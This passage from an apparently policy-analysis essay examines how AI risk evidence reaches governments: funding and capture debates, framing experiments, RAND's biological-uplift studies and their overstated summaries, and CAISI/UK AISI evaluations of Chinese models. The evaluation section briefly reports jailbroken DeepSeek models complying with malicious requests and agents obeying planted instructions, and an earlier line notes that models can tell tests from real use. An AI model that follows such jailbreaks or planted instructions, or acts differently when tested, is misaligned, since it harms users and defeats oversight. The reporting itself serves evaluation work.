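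How the team chose the articles strongly affected some of the results. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the articles that researchers had shared but in only 3 percent of the Reuters articles. The shared articles were deliberately selected to cover regulation and industry narratives, so the Reuters figure is a better guide to ordinary news coverage. But it counts only what Reuters reported, and successful lobbying often goes unreported.

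The readers also often disagreed. Before discussing their answers, they marked exactly the same mechanisms in 21 articles, some of the same ones in 44, and none of the same ones in 35. They then worked through the disagreements together and dropped the cases they could not resolve. This is a reasonable way to handle difficult judgments, but a different team could have reached a very different total.

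A more basic problem is that the team could have counted cases that fall well short of Carpenter and Moss's standard for proving capture. One of the 27 mechanisms is a government "adopting industry framing", which could cover an official who says that a rule would slow innovation, even if the rule really would. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure the extent of capture or its effects, but they still conclude that policymakers should treat it as an emergency.

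Both critics and employees of the AI industry can do careful research on it. But a count that depends this much on judgment would be more convincing if people who disagree about regulation had read the articles together. They could also have looked for influence by foundations and campaign groups in the same articles. The funders of Birhane's laboratory include the MacArthur Foundation and part of the Omidyar Group, the philanthropic network of eBay's founder.

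### Whether catastrophic risk crowds out present harms

Critics accused Open Philanthropy's network of agenda setting as well as conflicts of interest. In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Deborah Raji said that a focus on existential dangers would steer lawmakers away from harms that AI was already causing, such as bias, misinformation, threats to copyright and the loss of privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who co-wrote the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, called the concern with catastrophe "speculative science fiction" that bordered on fearmongering.

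Venkatasubramanian based his main argument on a feeling he described in Washington that "we get one shot and then Congress is going to stop paying attention". If that is true, a law about catastrophic risk could use up the only chance to pass one about discrimination.

RAND's spokesperson replied that analysts can and should discuss catastrophic risks alongside the other effects of AI, and CSET said that some of its researchers emphasized present harms. These replies are fair as far as research is concerned, because a think tank can hire more people to study both. They don't answer Venkatasubramanian, though, because senators' time is limited. The warnings were reaching senators, and after hearing RAND's Jeff Alstott and others testify in September 2023, Senator Mitt Romney said that they had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

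The dispute extended beyond Washington. In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Volunteers who helped organize it wrote in TIME that the most common objection they heard was that it distracted from present harms. They rejected the suspicion that the statement was an industry ploy, because most signatories were academics who did not work for companies. *Big bang, low bar* discusses an editorial in which Nature's editors told people to stop talking about "tomorrow’s AI doomsday".

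The House of Lords did not rule out a catastrophe, but it said fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers such as cyberattacks and disinformation, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

If present harms get too little attention, companies' access to officials may be a bigger cause than warnings about extinction. Wei and colleagues cite figures showing that industry hired 85 percent of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023. It also accounted for 77 percent of the registered meetings on AI held by senior members of the European Commission that year. At the Senate's closed forum in September 2023, 13 of the 22 reported guests were technology executives, according to Oxford Political Review. Raji, who was invited, complained publicly that the forum included too few people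 from civil society and universities.

Calling these risks "science fiction" is also less accurate than it was in 2023. Since then, developers have been unable to rule out that their models would help novices seeking biological weapons. Many models can now tell a test from real use, an ability that was once a common theme in speculation about AI that deceives its makers. By late 2026, AI agents were carrying out long software tasks with little supervision. A broker who now told a minister that there is no evidence for these dangers would be misleading the minister.

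An AI takeover is still a prediction, however, and Venkatasubramanian's questions about how likely it is and how certain anyone can be remain good ones. Present and future harms have also become harder to separate. A model that can break into computers is a problem for hospitals now, and it may be an early sign of worse harms. A hearing on that model could address the concerns of both sides, while a hearing on biased hiring software would do little for people worried about extinction.

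### Experiments on the public

The crowding-out charge includes the claim that people who hear about extinction worry less about everything else. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about existential risks. Others read about immediate harms or the benefits of AI, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing would not affect the results.

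Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second and third experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter. The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. Participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, even after reading about extinction.

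The results for immediate harms varied between experiments:

| Experiment in 2024 | Participants | Effect of existential headlines on views of immediate harms |
|---|---|---|
| February | 3,000 | AI seemed more capable of causing them (up 0.18 on a five-point scale) |
| May | 3,000 | Their impact seemed smaller (down 0.42 on a ten-point scale) |
| June | 4,800 | No clear change in their perceived impact or likelihood |

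The drop in May, which the critics would expect, narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested, and it did not recur in the larger June experiment. The safest conclusion is that a few headlines about extinction do little to change how people see immediate harms.

This is good evidence against the psychological claim, but legislators could neglect present harms without becoming less worried about them. A survey participant can give every risk a high rating, but a committee chair with time for four hearings has to leave something out, and may choose the subject that sounds most urgent or has the best-prepared witnesses. The participants also read five headlines once, whereas legislators hear the same message for years from people they trust.

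There are also reasons to expect less crowding out among legislators. They have staff to follow several subjects, and voters can push them back towards everyday problems. CSMaP's *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025) found that state legislators respond to both constituents and national politicians when setting priorities, and that politically engaged partisans in their states have the stronger influence.

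A direct test would count bills, hearings and hours of staff time by subject before and after warnings of catastrophe became common in 2023. But ChatGPT made every AI issue more prominent at about the same time, so a rise in work on present harms would not show whether the warnings had drawn attention away from those harms. It would be more useful to compare committees that heard many witnesses on catastrophe with similar committees that heard few. If the first group did less work on privacy and discrimination, the critics' case would be much stronger.

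Campaigners also study how AI risks are framed. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that public concern rises when messages are about nearby harms such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. They argue that talk of extinction has not produced lasting public pressure. A group worried mainly about extinction could take this as advice to campaign about jobs instead. Officials would then hear a lot about unemployment from people more worried about extinction, and might misjudge how strong the evidence on unemployment was.

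### Experiments on legislators

The best-known experiment on AI messages to legislators took place in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared. Schiff and Schiff worked with a nonpartisan AI think tank to email about 7,300 American state legislators (*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, 2024). Each office received one of six messages at random, with an invitation to a webinar about AI. Some messages told a story, some gave expert information with a fact sheet, and the control messages only described the think tank. The messages also differed in whether they emphasized economic and international competition or social and ethical problems. One story was about rivalry between the United States and China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error.

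The researchers measured whether anyone in the office clicked on a link, registered for the webinar or attended it. Compared with the control messages, expert information raised engagement by 28 percent and stories by 34 percent, according to the full paper, *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting*. The two were about equally effective. These are relative increases, so if 10 percent of offices had responded to the control message, about 13 percent would have responded to a story.

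The ethical and economic messages did equally well, and this held for both parties. Legislatures with more staff and resources responded more, as did those in states with less experience with AI policy. Schiff and Schiff point out that this is difficult for brokers because the legislatures that most need information are often the least able to use it.

The experiment shows that a think tank can get attention for either frame. It does not show that the messages changed anyone's opinion or vote, and the clicks may have come from aides. It also does not settle whether attention to catastrophe crowds out attention to present harms, because it did not compare the two and each office got only one message. A better test would offer legislators several briefings on AI and measure whether adding one on catastrophe reduced attendance at the others.

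Experiments on subjects other than AI suggest that the influence of expert information depends heavily on who provides it. *Limits of Lobbying* reports four experiments in two state legislatures, in which three lobbyists gave legislators expert information about policy. There was no evidence that this changed the legislators' positions, but the same information did have an influence when a legislative staffer provided it. This fits models of cheap talk, in which decision-makers discount advice from someone whose bias they know. It also suggests that a fellow working inside an office may be more persuasive than a lobbyist with the same briefing, which makes the fellow's selection and training more important.

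Stories have attracted attention in other fields too. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention* describes five randomized trials on substance use policy, each involving thousands of emails. The recipients were legislators who had already championed the issue, so the results may not apply to people who have never thought about it. The political scientist Adam Zelizer described another experiment to the Niskanen Center, in which he met about 75 state legislators in person. He briefed each legislator on four bills chosen at random from a set of 16 real ones, so that he could compare positions on bills with and without a briefing. A researcher could do the same with AI bills and vary the framing, which would come much closer to measuring an effect on policy than counting clicks does.

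Ethical and economic messages were equally successful in 2021, but that may not have lasted. *How new issues become polarized* draws on a survey of 129 legislators in 44 states and on debates in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. It notes that early American AI policy seemed bipartisan and raises the question of whether it will stay that way. If a frame becomes associated with one party, a broker who uses it may lose the other party's attention, however good the evidence is.

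### Risks without a funded broker

Coefficient Giving backs a focus on catastrophic risk, defence contractors and national security think tanks back a focus on competition with China, and the technology industry backs a focus on innovation. Work on some present harms also has wealthy supporters, as the list of donors to Birhane's laboratory shows. A government that listened to all these groups could still miss a risk that none of them pays anyone to study.

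Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, argue that two effects of relying too much on AI have been neglected. One is deskilling, in which people lose abilities they no longer practise, and the other is addiction to chatbots. They searched technical documents from seven leading developers for words connected with various risks. Discrimination, harmful content and misuse came up regularly, but deskilling and addiction received little attention. They also searched the titles and abstracts of papers from leading AI conferences. Of about 18,000 papers in 2025, only 10 concerned threats to users' thinking or mental health. They found two papers on addiction in these proceedings and none on deskilling.

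They suggest several reasons, but concede that the list rests heavily on their own impressions. Companies work first on risks that the law already covers, and have little financial incentive to make people use their products less. Violent images are easier to detect than a slow loss of skill, so researchers can publish on them sooner. Because academics depend on the companies' models and money, they tend to follow the companies' interests.

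A search like this can miss papers that use different words. Psychologists and doctors, who are more likely to study addiction, mostly publish outside the conferences searched. The results therefore show a gap in technical AI research. An AI institute that recruits mainly from those conferences would probably share that gap, but a health ministry with good contacts among psychiatrists might not.

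A government could look for other gaps by counting the studies, grants, briefings and hearings devoted to each risk on a broad list, then comparing those counts with the evidence of harm. Grant announcements like OpenAI's would help, since they can show what funders leave out.

The list of risks could come from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, whose classification has seven broad areas. But such lists draw mainly on published research, so a risk that nobody has studied may not appear on them. Complaints to consumer agencies, court cases, and reports from teachers and doctors can reveal problems before any funder takes an interest. These sources are less likely to reveal harms that people don't notice, such as a gradual loss of skill, or harms to people whom officials rarely hear from. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that the whole dispute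 over present and future harms also fails to capture what AI may do in poorer countries.

A risk that no broker raises with governments may be unimportant, since funders sometimes ignore a subject for good reasons. But a ministry can't tell from a lack of evidence alone whether researchers searched and found nothing or never searched. It could find out by asking how many people had looked, with what methods and for how long. If nobody had looked, a small study of deskilling among junior programmers or medical trainees, for example, would cost little compared with the grants that already support work on better-known risks.

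## What is lost between the research and the briefing

A ministry that pays for a study of deskilling may never read it. One person will summarize the study, another will turn the summary into a policy brief, and the minister may hear two sentences of the brief. Everyone who shortens the study has to leave things out. This becomes selective translation when they leave out findings, doubts or conditions unevenly, as when an adviser mentions every weakness of a reassuring study and none of an alarming one.

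### What drops out

Suppose researchers ask 100 novices to break into a practice computer network. Half can use an AI model and the internet, and half only the internet. With AI, 12 of 50 succeed, and without it, 9 of 50 do. That is a difference of 6 percentage points, but with so few people the true effect could plausibly be anything from a 10-point drop in the success rate to a 22-point rise.

The researchers report the full results, but someone summarizing the paper might write only that AI made "no significant difference", a technical phrase that most readers will misunderstand. In the policy brief, this becomes "AI makes no difference", and the minister hears that AI doesn't help hackers. A different writer might mention the 12 people who succeeded with AI but not the 9 who succeeded without it. The minister then hears that a quarter of novices can break into a network with AI.

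The reassuring version omits the uncertainty, and the alarming version omits the comparison group. Both probably also omit the test conditions, such as which models the novices used and how long they had. The test date matters especially, because a reassuring result can soon be out of date if newer models can do what older ones could not.

Advisers may also omit null results, which show no clear effect. An adviser with five minutes to speak has little reason to spend one of them on such a study. The official then hears only about studies that found an effect, like the official in the earlier example who saw five of the ten studies.

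The spoken briefing is the hardest step to study because it usually leaves no public text to compare with the paper. The listener has no footnotes to check and may remember only the conclusion.

### Exaggeration in health press releases

Researchers have measured similar losses in health news, where universities issue press releases about new papers and journalists write stories from those releases. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, examined 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, comparing each with the original paper and any news stories about it (668 stories in total).

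They counted a statement as exaggerated if it went further than the paper did, by giving readers stronger advice, making a stronger causal claim when the study had found only a correlation, or making claims about humans based on research on animals or cells. *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) repeated the analysis with 348 press releases from 2014 and 2015.

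| Type of exaggeration | Year of press releases | Press releases that exaggerated | News stories that exaggerated when the press release did | News stories that exaggerated when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 2011 | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Advice | 2014–15 | 51% | 49% | 60% |
| Cause | 2011 | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Cause | 2014–15 | 27% | 82% | 16% |
| Animals to humans | 2011 | 36% | 86% | 10% |
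| Animals to humans | 2014–15 | 21% | 72% | 9% |

The results for advice did not replicate in the second sample. Bratton and colleagues suspect this was partly because their definition counted sensible additions, such as a warning not to eat too much chocolate, as exaggeration. The other two patterns were almost the same in both samples. Most of the exaggeration was already in the press release, so it came from the universities that had done the research. This doesn't prove that the press releases misled the journalists, since a press officer and a journalist might each exaggerate an exciting study independently.

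Exaggerated press releases did not clearly get more coverage. In 2011, 57 percent of press releases with exaggerated causal claims led to at least one news story, compared with 50 percent of those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Bratton and colleagues found almost no difference for causal claims, although they cite a Dutch study in which exaggerated press releases were 1.5 times as likely to get coverage. Caveats were rare in the 2011 press releases, but Sumner and colleagues found no sign that including them discouraged journalists.

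People who write press releases may also respond to criticism. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* reports that 28 percent of press releases about correlations overstated causation in 2014 and 13 percent did in 2015, after an earlier study of health news had received wide publicity. The samples were small, so the drop may have been due to chance.

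Unlike newspaper readers, ministers can ask questions, and their advisers may have to answer for mistakes. But the health studies suggest that a government should not assume a summary is accurate just because it comes from the organization that did the research. Researchers could study AI the same way, by comparing policy briefs with the papers they cite.

### RAND's first report on AI and biological attacks

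RAND's research on biological weapons shows how one AI finding changed as it moved towards government. In October 2023, when RAND was also advising the White House on its executive order, its researchers published preliminary results on whether AI could help someone plan a biological attack. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2023) found that AI models could produce concerning text, but left the practical effect of that text to future research.

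RAND kept this caveat when it summarized the work in its newsletter for policymakers. *Could AI Be Misused to Plan Biological Attacks?* (2023) warns that the models' answers "could assist in planning a biological attack", and in the next sentence says that nobody yet knew whether this added to the threat from information already online. An adviser who repeated only the warning would have alarmed an official about something that was equally true of a search engine.

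In December 2023, leaders of the House Science Committee from both parties wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which was preparing to fund AI safety research. They complained that researchers in the field often cited one another, published results that others could not reproduce, and avoided outside review. They wanted the agency to choose its partners carefully.

These were reasonable complaints about a collection of worrying AI answers with no comparison group. In its next report, RAND cited the committee's statement and promised to replace anecdotes with measurements. It only partly addressed the complaint about reproducibility, because it described its method in detail but did not name the AI models.

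### The 2024 follow-up

The follow-up, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), compared 12 teams of three researchers playing attackers. In each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet and two also had an AI model. The teams had seven weeks and up to 80 hours per person to write a plan, which experts in biology and security then scored for feasibility on a nine-point scale.

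The plans written with AI scored 0.22 points lower on average. A difference at least this large would arise by chance about 64 percent of the time if AI had no effect. None of the 12 plans was workable. The models refused to answer many questions, and some teams gave up on them and used a search engine.

With only 12 teams, the study could have missed a real effect. The published scores imply a 95 percent confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse with AI to about 0.8 points better. An improvement of 0.8 would have raised the average plan from 3.5 to 4.3, still well short of the 7 that RAND considered satisfactory. Mouton and colleagues acknowledged that the participants' inexperience or the study's design could have produced a null result even if AI did pose a threat.

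The make-up of the team seemed to matter more than access to AI. RAND added three further teams, and the one with the most experience of AI models scored higher than any other team in the study. The researchers put this down mainly to the team's careful reading of published research. Its score is hard to compare with the others because fewer experts judged its plan, and those experts skipped the group discussion that had lowered the other teams' scores.

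RAND's own summary left out most of these doubts. *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024), a RAND newsletter item from January 25, told policymakers that existing models could not help to plan an attack and did not increase the risk of one. It mentioned that AI was still developing and that more research would be important, but not the number of teams or the possibility that the study had missed an effect.

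Walsh (2024), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argued that RAND's conclusion might be overstated because the teams had only written plans. He had a similar concern about an OpenAI study, which concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" in creating biological threats. That study had tested only whether people could find information. Critics of the OpenAI study also objected to its use of a statistical correction, without which the difference AI made would have been statistically significant.

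### How officials used it

That July, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, drew on RAND's follow-up while deciding whether the government should restrict AI models whose weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) anyone can download. *Public Safety*, a chapter of the resulting report, cites the study several times.

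In one passage, NTIA cites RAND and describes it as unclear how much open models add to what people can find elsewhere. Soon afterwards it states as a fact that no current model gives any more help than the internet. RAND had tested two unnamed models from the summer of 2023, and only on planning. The table shows how the claim became broader and more certain:

| Source | Wording |
|---|---|
| Results in the RAND report | "no significant difference in the viability" of the plans |
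| Key findings in the RAND report | Planning an attack "currently lies beyond their capability frontier" |
| Abstract from RAND | AI models "did not measurably change the risk" |
| Newsletter from RAND | AI models "are not capable of helping to facilitate or plan such an attack" |
| NTIA | "No current models, proprietary or widely available, offer uplift" |

We can't be sure that NTIA based its sentence on RAND's work. The footnote to that sentence doesn't cite RAND's work or any other test of chatbots. It mentions only a possible counterexample, a model that predicts protein shapes. NTIA also warned that future models might be dangerous and that earlier tests might not cover every open model.

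NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* advised the government not to restrict open weights for the time being. The advice may have been right, since NTIA also weighed the benefits of open models for research and cyber defence. But an official who read only the sentence about current models would have thought researchers had settled a question they had barely begun to test.

The summary may overstate the result simply because a firm answer is easier to write and remember than a null result with a wide margin of error. RAND's funding does not explain the overstatement, because a summary slanted to please Open Philanthropy would have been more alarming.

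### What studies found in 2025 and 2026

In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested novices directly, using better models than earlier researchers had. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five laboratory tasks that required skills with both peaceful and dangerous uses. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models with no safety filters.

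The main measure was how many people completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). So few people finished that this comparison could not rule out a large effect in either direction.

The AI group did better on most other measures. It had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant when the researchers counted everyone who took part. A larger share of the AI group also got through at 21 of the 22 steps they tracked. Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

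A broker could truthfully tell a minister that AI did not help novices in the trial finish the work, or that it helped them get further at almost every step. Either statement alone would be misleading. Taken in full, the trial found that AI probably gave a modest benefit and that an increase of more than 2.6 times was unlikely. The trial's funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, which would presumably prefer the first statement.

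AI helped novices much more with work on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for some of them. Experts had also answered four of the question sets using only the internet, and novices with AI did better than the experts on three of the four. The AI models often did better on their own than novices did with them, which suggests that the novices were not using them well.

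Even this paper's abstract is less precise than the research behind it. It describes novices with AI as "4.16× more accurate", but that figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer rather than the share of right answers. Accuracy rose roughly three-and-a-half-fold, from about 5 percent to a little over 17 percent. That is still a large improvement, but a minister who heard only that AI had quadrupled accuracy would not know that the novices still got most answers wrong.

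The two results are compatible, because one study tested answers and the other tested laboratory work. Groups also disagreed about which kind of evidence mattered most. In December 2025, RAND published a paper with almost the opposite message to its January 2024 newsletter. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued that three models from 2024 could already guide a motivated person towards making a biological weapon. They thought many safety assessments gave a false sense of security by exaggerating the importance of hands-on skill.

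RAND may have changed its message partly because the models had improved, but the method had changed too. The 2024 report compared people with and without AI. Brent and McKelvey talked with the models and judged whether the instructions the models gave were accurate. RAND's summary of their paper describes no comparison with people using only the internet. Accurate instructions are good evidence of what a model knows, but weaker evidence for the claim in the paper's title that models increase risk.

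AI models are also starting to operate specialist software themselves. Lee, Worland and colleagues found in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (2026) that AI agents could take the first steps in using biological tools, which might reduce the expertise a person needs. Tests of people with chatbots may therefore become less and less informative about the risk.

### Whether the early briefings were wrong

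RAND's October 2023 newsletter was fair if officials read both sentences. The January 2024 newsletter and NTIA's chapter were too reassuring, because they treated a small study's failure to find an effect as proof that there was none.

They may still have been close to the truth about the models of 2023. Two years later, much better models gave novices only modest help in a laboratory, so the earlier ones probably gave little. An official who relied on the newsletter in early 2024 was more misled about how much researchers knew than about the danger. Relying on it in 2026 would have been a mistake, after novices with AI had outperformed experts on several sets of questions. The laboratory trial will go out of date too, because developers have released far more capable models since the summer of 2025.

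### What people cite when they write to regulators

Research also reaches the US government through public comments, which anyone can submit when a federal agency proposes a rule or asks for information. If a comment doesn't cite its sources, officials have the commenter's version of the research but no reference to the original. In November 2026, Tran and colleagues published a study of comments on AI policy, which found that businesses cited fewer sources than most other groups.

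They began with 13,698 comments sent to 10 agencies. They removed comments shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals, along with near-identical letters from mass campaigns. This left 2,664. An AI model extracted the citations, and the researchers checked its accuracy against comments they had labelled by hand. They then estimated how often each group cited sources compared with businesses, for comments of the same length:

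| Commenters | All sources | Research articles |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses | 1 | 1 |
| Individuals | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Government bodies | 2.2 | 5.6 |
| Civil society groups | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| Universities | 2.4 | about 8 |

Companies cited less evidence in their comments than every group except individuals, and mostly cited websites. If they were using comments to flood regulators with information, they should have cited the most, so Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that comments alone produce information capture.

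The result is useful but limited. A company can overwhelm an agency with uncited technical detail, some of which might be in the supplementary attachments that the researchers left out. They also did not examine how commenters used each source. They describe civil society groups as honest brokers because these groups cite many kinds of evidence, but an advocate can cite fifty sources that all support the same policy.

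Preprints, papers not yet peer reviewed when the comment arrived, made up 41.9 percent of the citations to research articles. No type of commenter relied on them significantly more than businesses did, after the researchers allowed for differences between individual organizations. About 44 percent of the preprints later appeared in a peer-reviewed publication, and more may follow. Regulators who refused to read preprints would be left with evidence about old models, but they should know which results other scientists have reviewed.

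More than half of the 779 commenters in this part of the study also cited themselves at least once, but 38 organizations accounted for 55 percent of all self-citations. These were 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations or coalitions. An official who read several comments from one of them might see a long list of sources without noticing how many were the organization's own. The risk of information capture may therefore come from a few prolific organizations of different kinds rather than from industry as a whole.

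Even a comment that an agency discusses may change little. Alexander Love's analysis of 854 federal rules, cited by Tran and colleagues, found that when agencies mentioned a public comment, they left the binding text unchanged about two thirds of the time. Agencies may discuss a comment mainly to protect a rule against legal challenge.

### How little research both parties cite

Another problem in Congress is that the two parties seldom cite the same research. In *Partisan Disparities in the Use of Science in Policy*, Furnas, LaPira and Wang (2025) studied the scientific papers that congressional committees and think tanks cite. Only 5 percent of those papers were cited by both sides, as Tran and colleagues report.

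Some of this gap would exist without any bias, because there are millions of papers to choose from and a committee that holds hearings on farming will cite different ones from a committee that holds hearings on energy. But the figure still means that a Republican office and a Democratic office can have well-referenced briefs that share almost no evidence. If one office's brief on AI and biology relied on the laboratory trial and the other's on the computer-based study, their staff could argue without realizing that they were describing different tests.

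### Translating China's aims

Officials depend even more on brokers when the evidence is in a language they can't read. Congress created the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000 to advise it on China. In November 2024, the commission's leading recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people at every kind of mental work.

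The case for a race depends largely on whether China's government is racing too. Jacob Helberg, a member of the commission who also advised the chief executive of the defence software company Palantir, told Reuters that it was. The journalist Garrison Lovely objected that the commission's long report contained little evidence of a Chinese state effort to build AGI. Both could be partly right, since Chinese companies such as DeepSeek openly say that AGI is their goal, but this does not show that the government has a programme to build it.

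Translation makes the evidence harder to judge. The Chinese term *tongyong rengong zhineng* can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, which would include an ordinary chatbot. The Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership, used the term in April 2023 when it called for attention to the technology's development. An American official who reads "AGI" in the translation will see a rival in a race to surpass human intelligence, while one who reads "general-purpose AI" will see a government that wants a successful software industry.

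In the same sentence, the Politburo also called for attention to preventing risks. A broker who quoted only the first half would make China look less interested in safety than its leaders claimed to be, and stressing only the second half could make it look too cautious to compete. Public statements can be insincere, so officials would learn more from what the Chinese government pays for, such as whether it is buying computing power for a few very large models or subsidizing the use of AI in factories.

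## Dependence on governments and AI companies for access

A broker that doesn't need to please donors may still depend on someone with a stake in its findings. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests Chinese AI models with public money. But it is part of the Commerce Department, which it also advises, and the department picks its director and can stop it from publishing. Private evaluators face a similar problem with AI companies. METR refuses donations from these companies, but it can't test an unreleased model unless the developer gives it access.

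### New names and new remits

Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes around the time of the first international AI safety summit, in November 2023. The British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the American one CAISI, complaining that national security had served as a cover for censorship and regulation. Both governments also changed what the institutes were supposed to study:

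| Institute | Early subjects | Changes announced with the new name |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Everything from bias and misinformation to people losing control of AI | Bias and free speech left the remit. Fraud and child sexual abuse joined weapons and cyberattacks as priorities. |
| United States | Safety tests, standards, and ways to identify AI-generated content | The focus moved to cyber, biological and chemical risks. Hidden flaws and foreign influence in rivals' AI entered the remit, as did opposing foreign rules that burden American companies. |

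Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* describes the American change as a move from "safety" towards "innovation". The change in Britain was smaller. The institute there kept studying whether people could lose control of AI, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers two years of tests in areas "critical to national security and public safety".

Elected governments are entitled to decide what their laboratories study, and Britain has other public bodies that deal with discrimination. CAISI's duty to oppose foreign regulation of American companies is harder to defend, because if CAISI reported a serious danger in an American model, it would give foreign governments a reason to regulate the company that made it.

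In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration also told CAISI to study whether Chinese models censored information or repeated the Communist Party's talking points. CAISI's British counterpart had recently stopped studying bias in any model.

### From DeepSeek to Kimi K3

In September 2025, CAISI published its first large evaluation of Chinese models, comparing three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, or standard tests. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. AI agents built on that DeepSeek model were also about 12 times as likely as those built on American models to obey malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese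 government narratives as the American models did.

Lutnick announced that American AI "dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. CAISI's test results were a good reason not to run DeepSeek agents without extra protection, but they could not support a warning about foreign AI in general because the tests covered only one foreign company's models.

Two months later, CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI. CAISI called it the most capable Chinese model so far, though still behind the leading American ones. It took the model as a sign that China's AI sector was gaining depth and did not present the result as an American victory.

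CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, jointly tested Moonshot's next major model, Kimi K3. They published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on July 23, a week after the model's release. In one test, Kimi K3 had to write programs that exploited 41 known flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser. It scored 32 percent, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2, previously the best hacking model with downloadable weights. Kimi K3 never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the leading American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

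In the other test, the models attacked a simulated company network. The full attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the leading American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts, while the best two American models had done so in six and seven out of ten.

The institutes called these results preliminary and explained that the way Moonshot hosted the model had restricted which tests they could run. Kimi K3's overall score came from a single benchmark, whereas other models' scores came from many. The simulated network had no defenders, and setting off an alarm had no consequences for a model.

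Politicians from both parties then used the parts of the assessment that suited them. Lutnick correctly wrote that Kimi K3 "remains behind America's leading frontier AI models", but didn't mention that it could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, quoted the finding that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. He didn't mention how far it trailed the American models, or that the testers had switched off those models' safeguards to measure their full abilities. The assessment therefore cannot show whether the American safeguards would have worked any better.

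The evidence that politics shaped these evaluations is therefore strong for the announcements and weak for the measurements. An agency that wanted only to flatter American companies would probably not have reported that a downloadable Chinese model could break into a company network. The Decoder noted that CAISI's trend lines for both countries were rising. Britain's participation also made it harder for the US government to distort the results, and UK AISI planned to test Kimi K3 separately with the tasks it had already given to GLM-5.2 and a newer DeepSeek model. Researchers could then investigate any differences between the two governments' results.

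Politics could still have affected which tests CAISI ran and which results it released. The Kimi K3 assessment covered only hacking. That may have been all the institutes could manage in a week, but Khanna suspected that CAISI had stopped reporting on Chinese propaganda altogether.

### CAISI's leadership and its silence

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead CAISI, but he was out after four days. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reports the department's account that it picked Chris Fall instead while Burns was still completing the hiring process. An official said the department had decided to go in a different direction. Straight Arrow News reported that the administration pushed Burns out because of his ties to Anthropic.

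The department presumably knew where Burns had worked when it chose him. One could reasonably object to someone who had just left Anthropic overseeing tests of its models and its competitors', but the department could have barred him from decisions about his former employers. The speed of the reversal suggests somebody with more power objected, although the department didn't say who or why in its statement.

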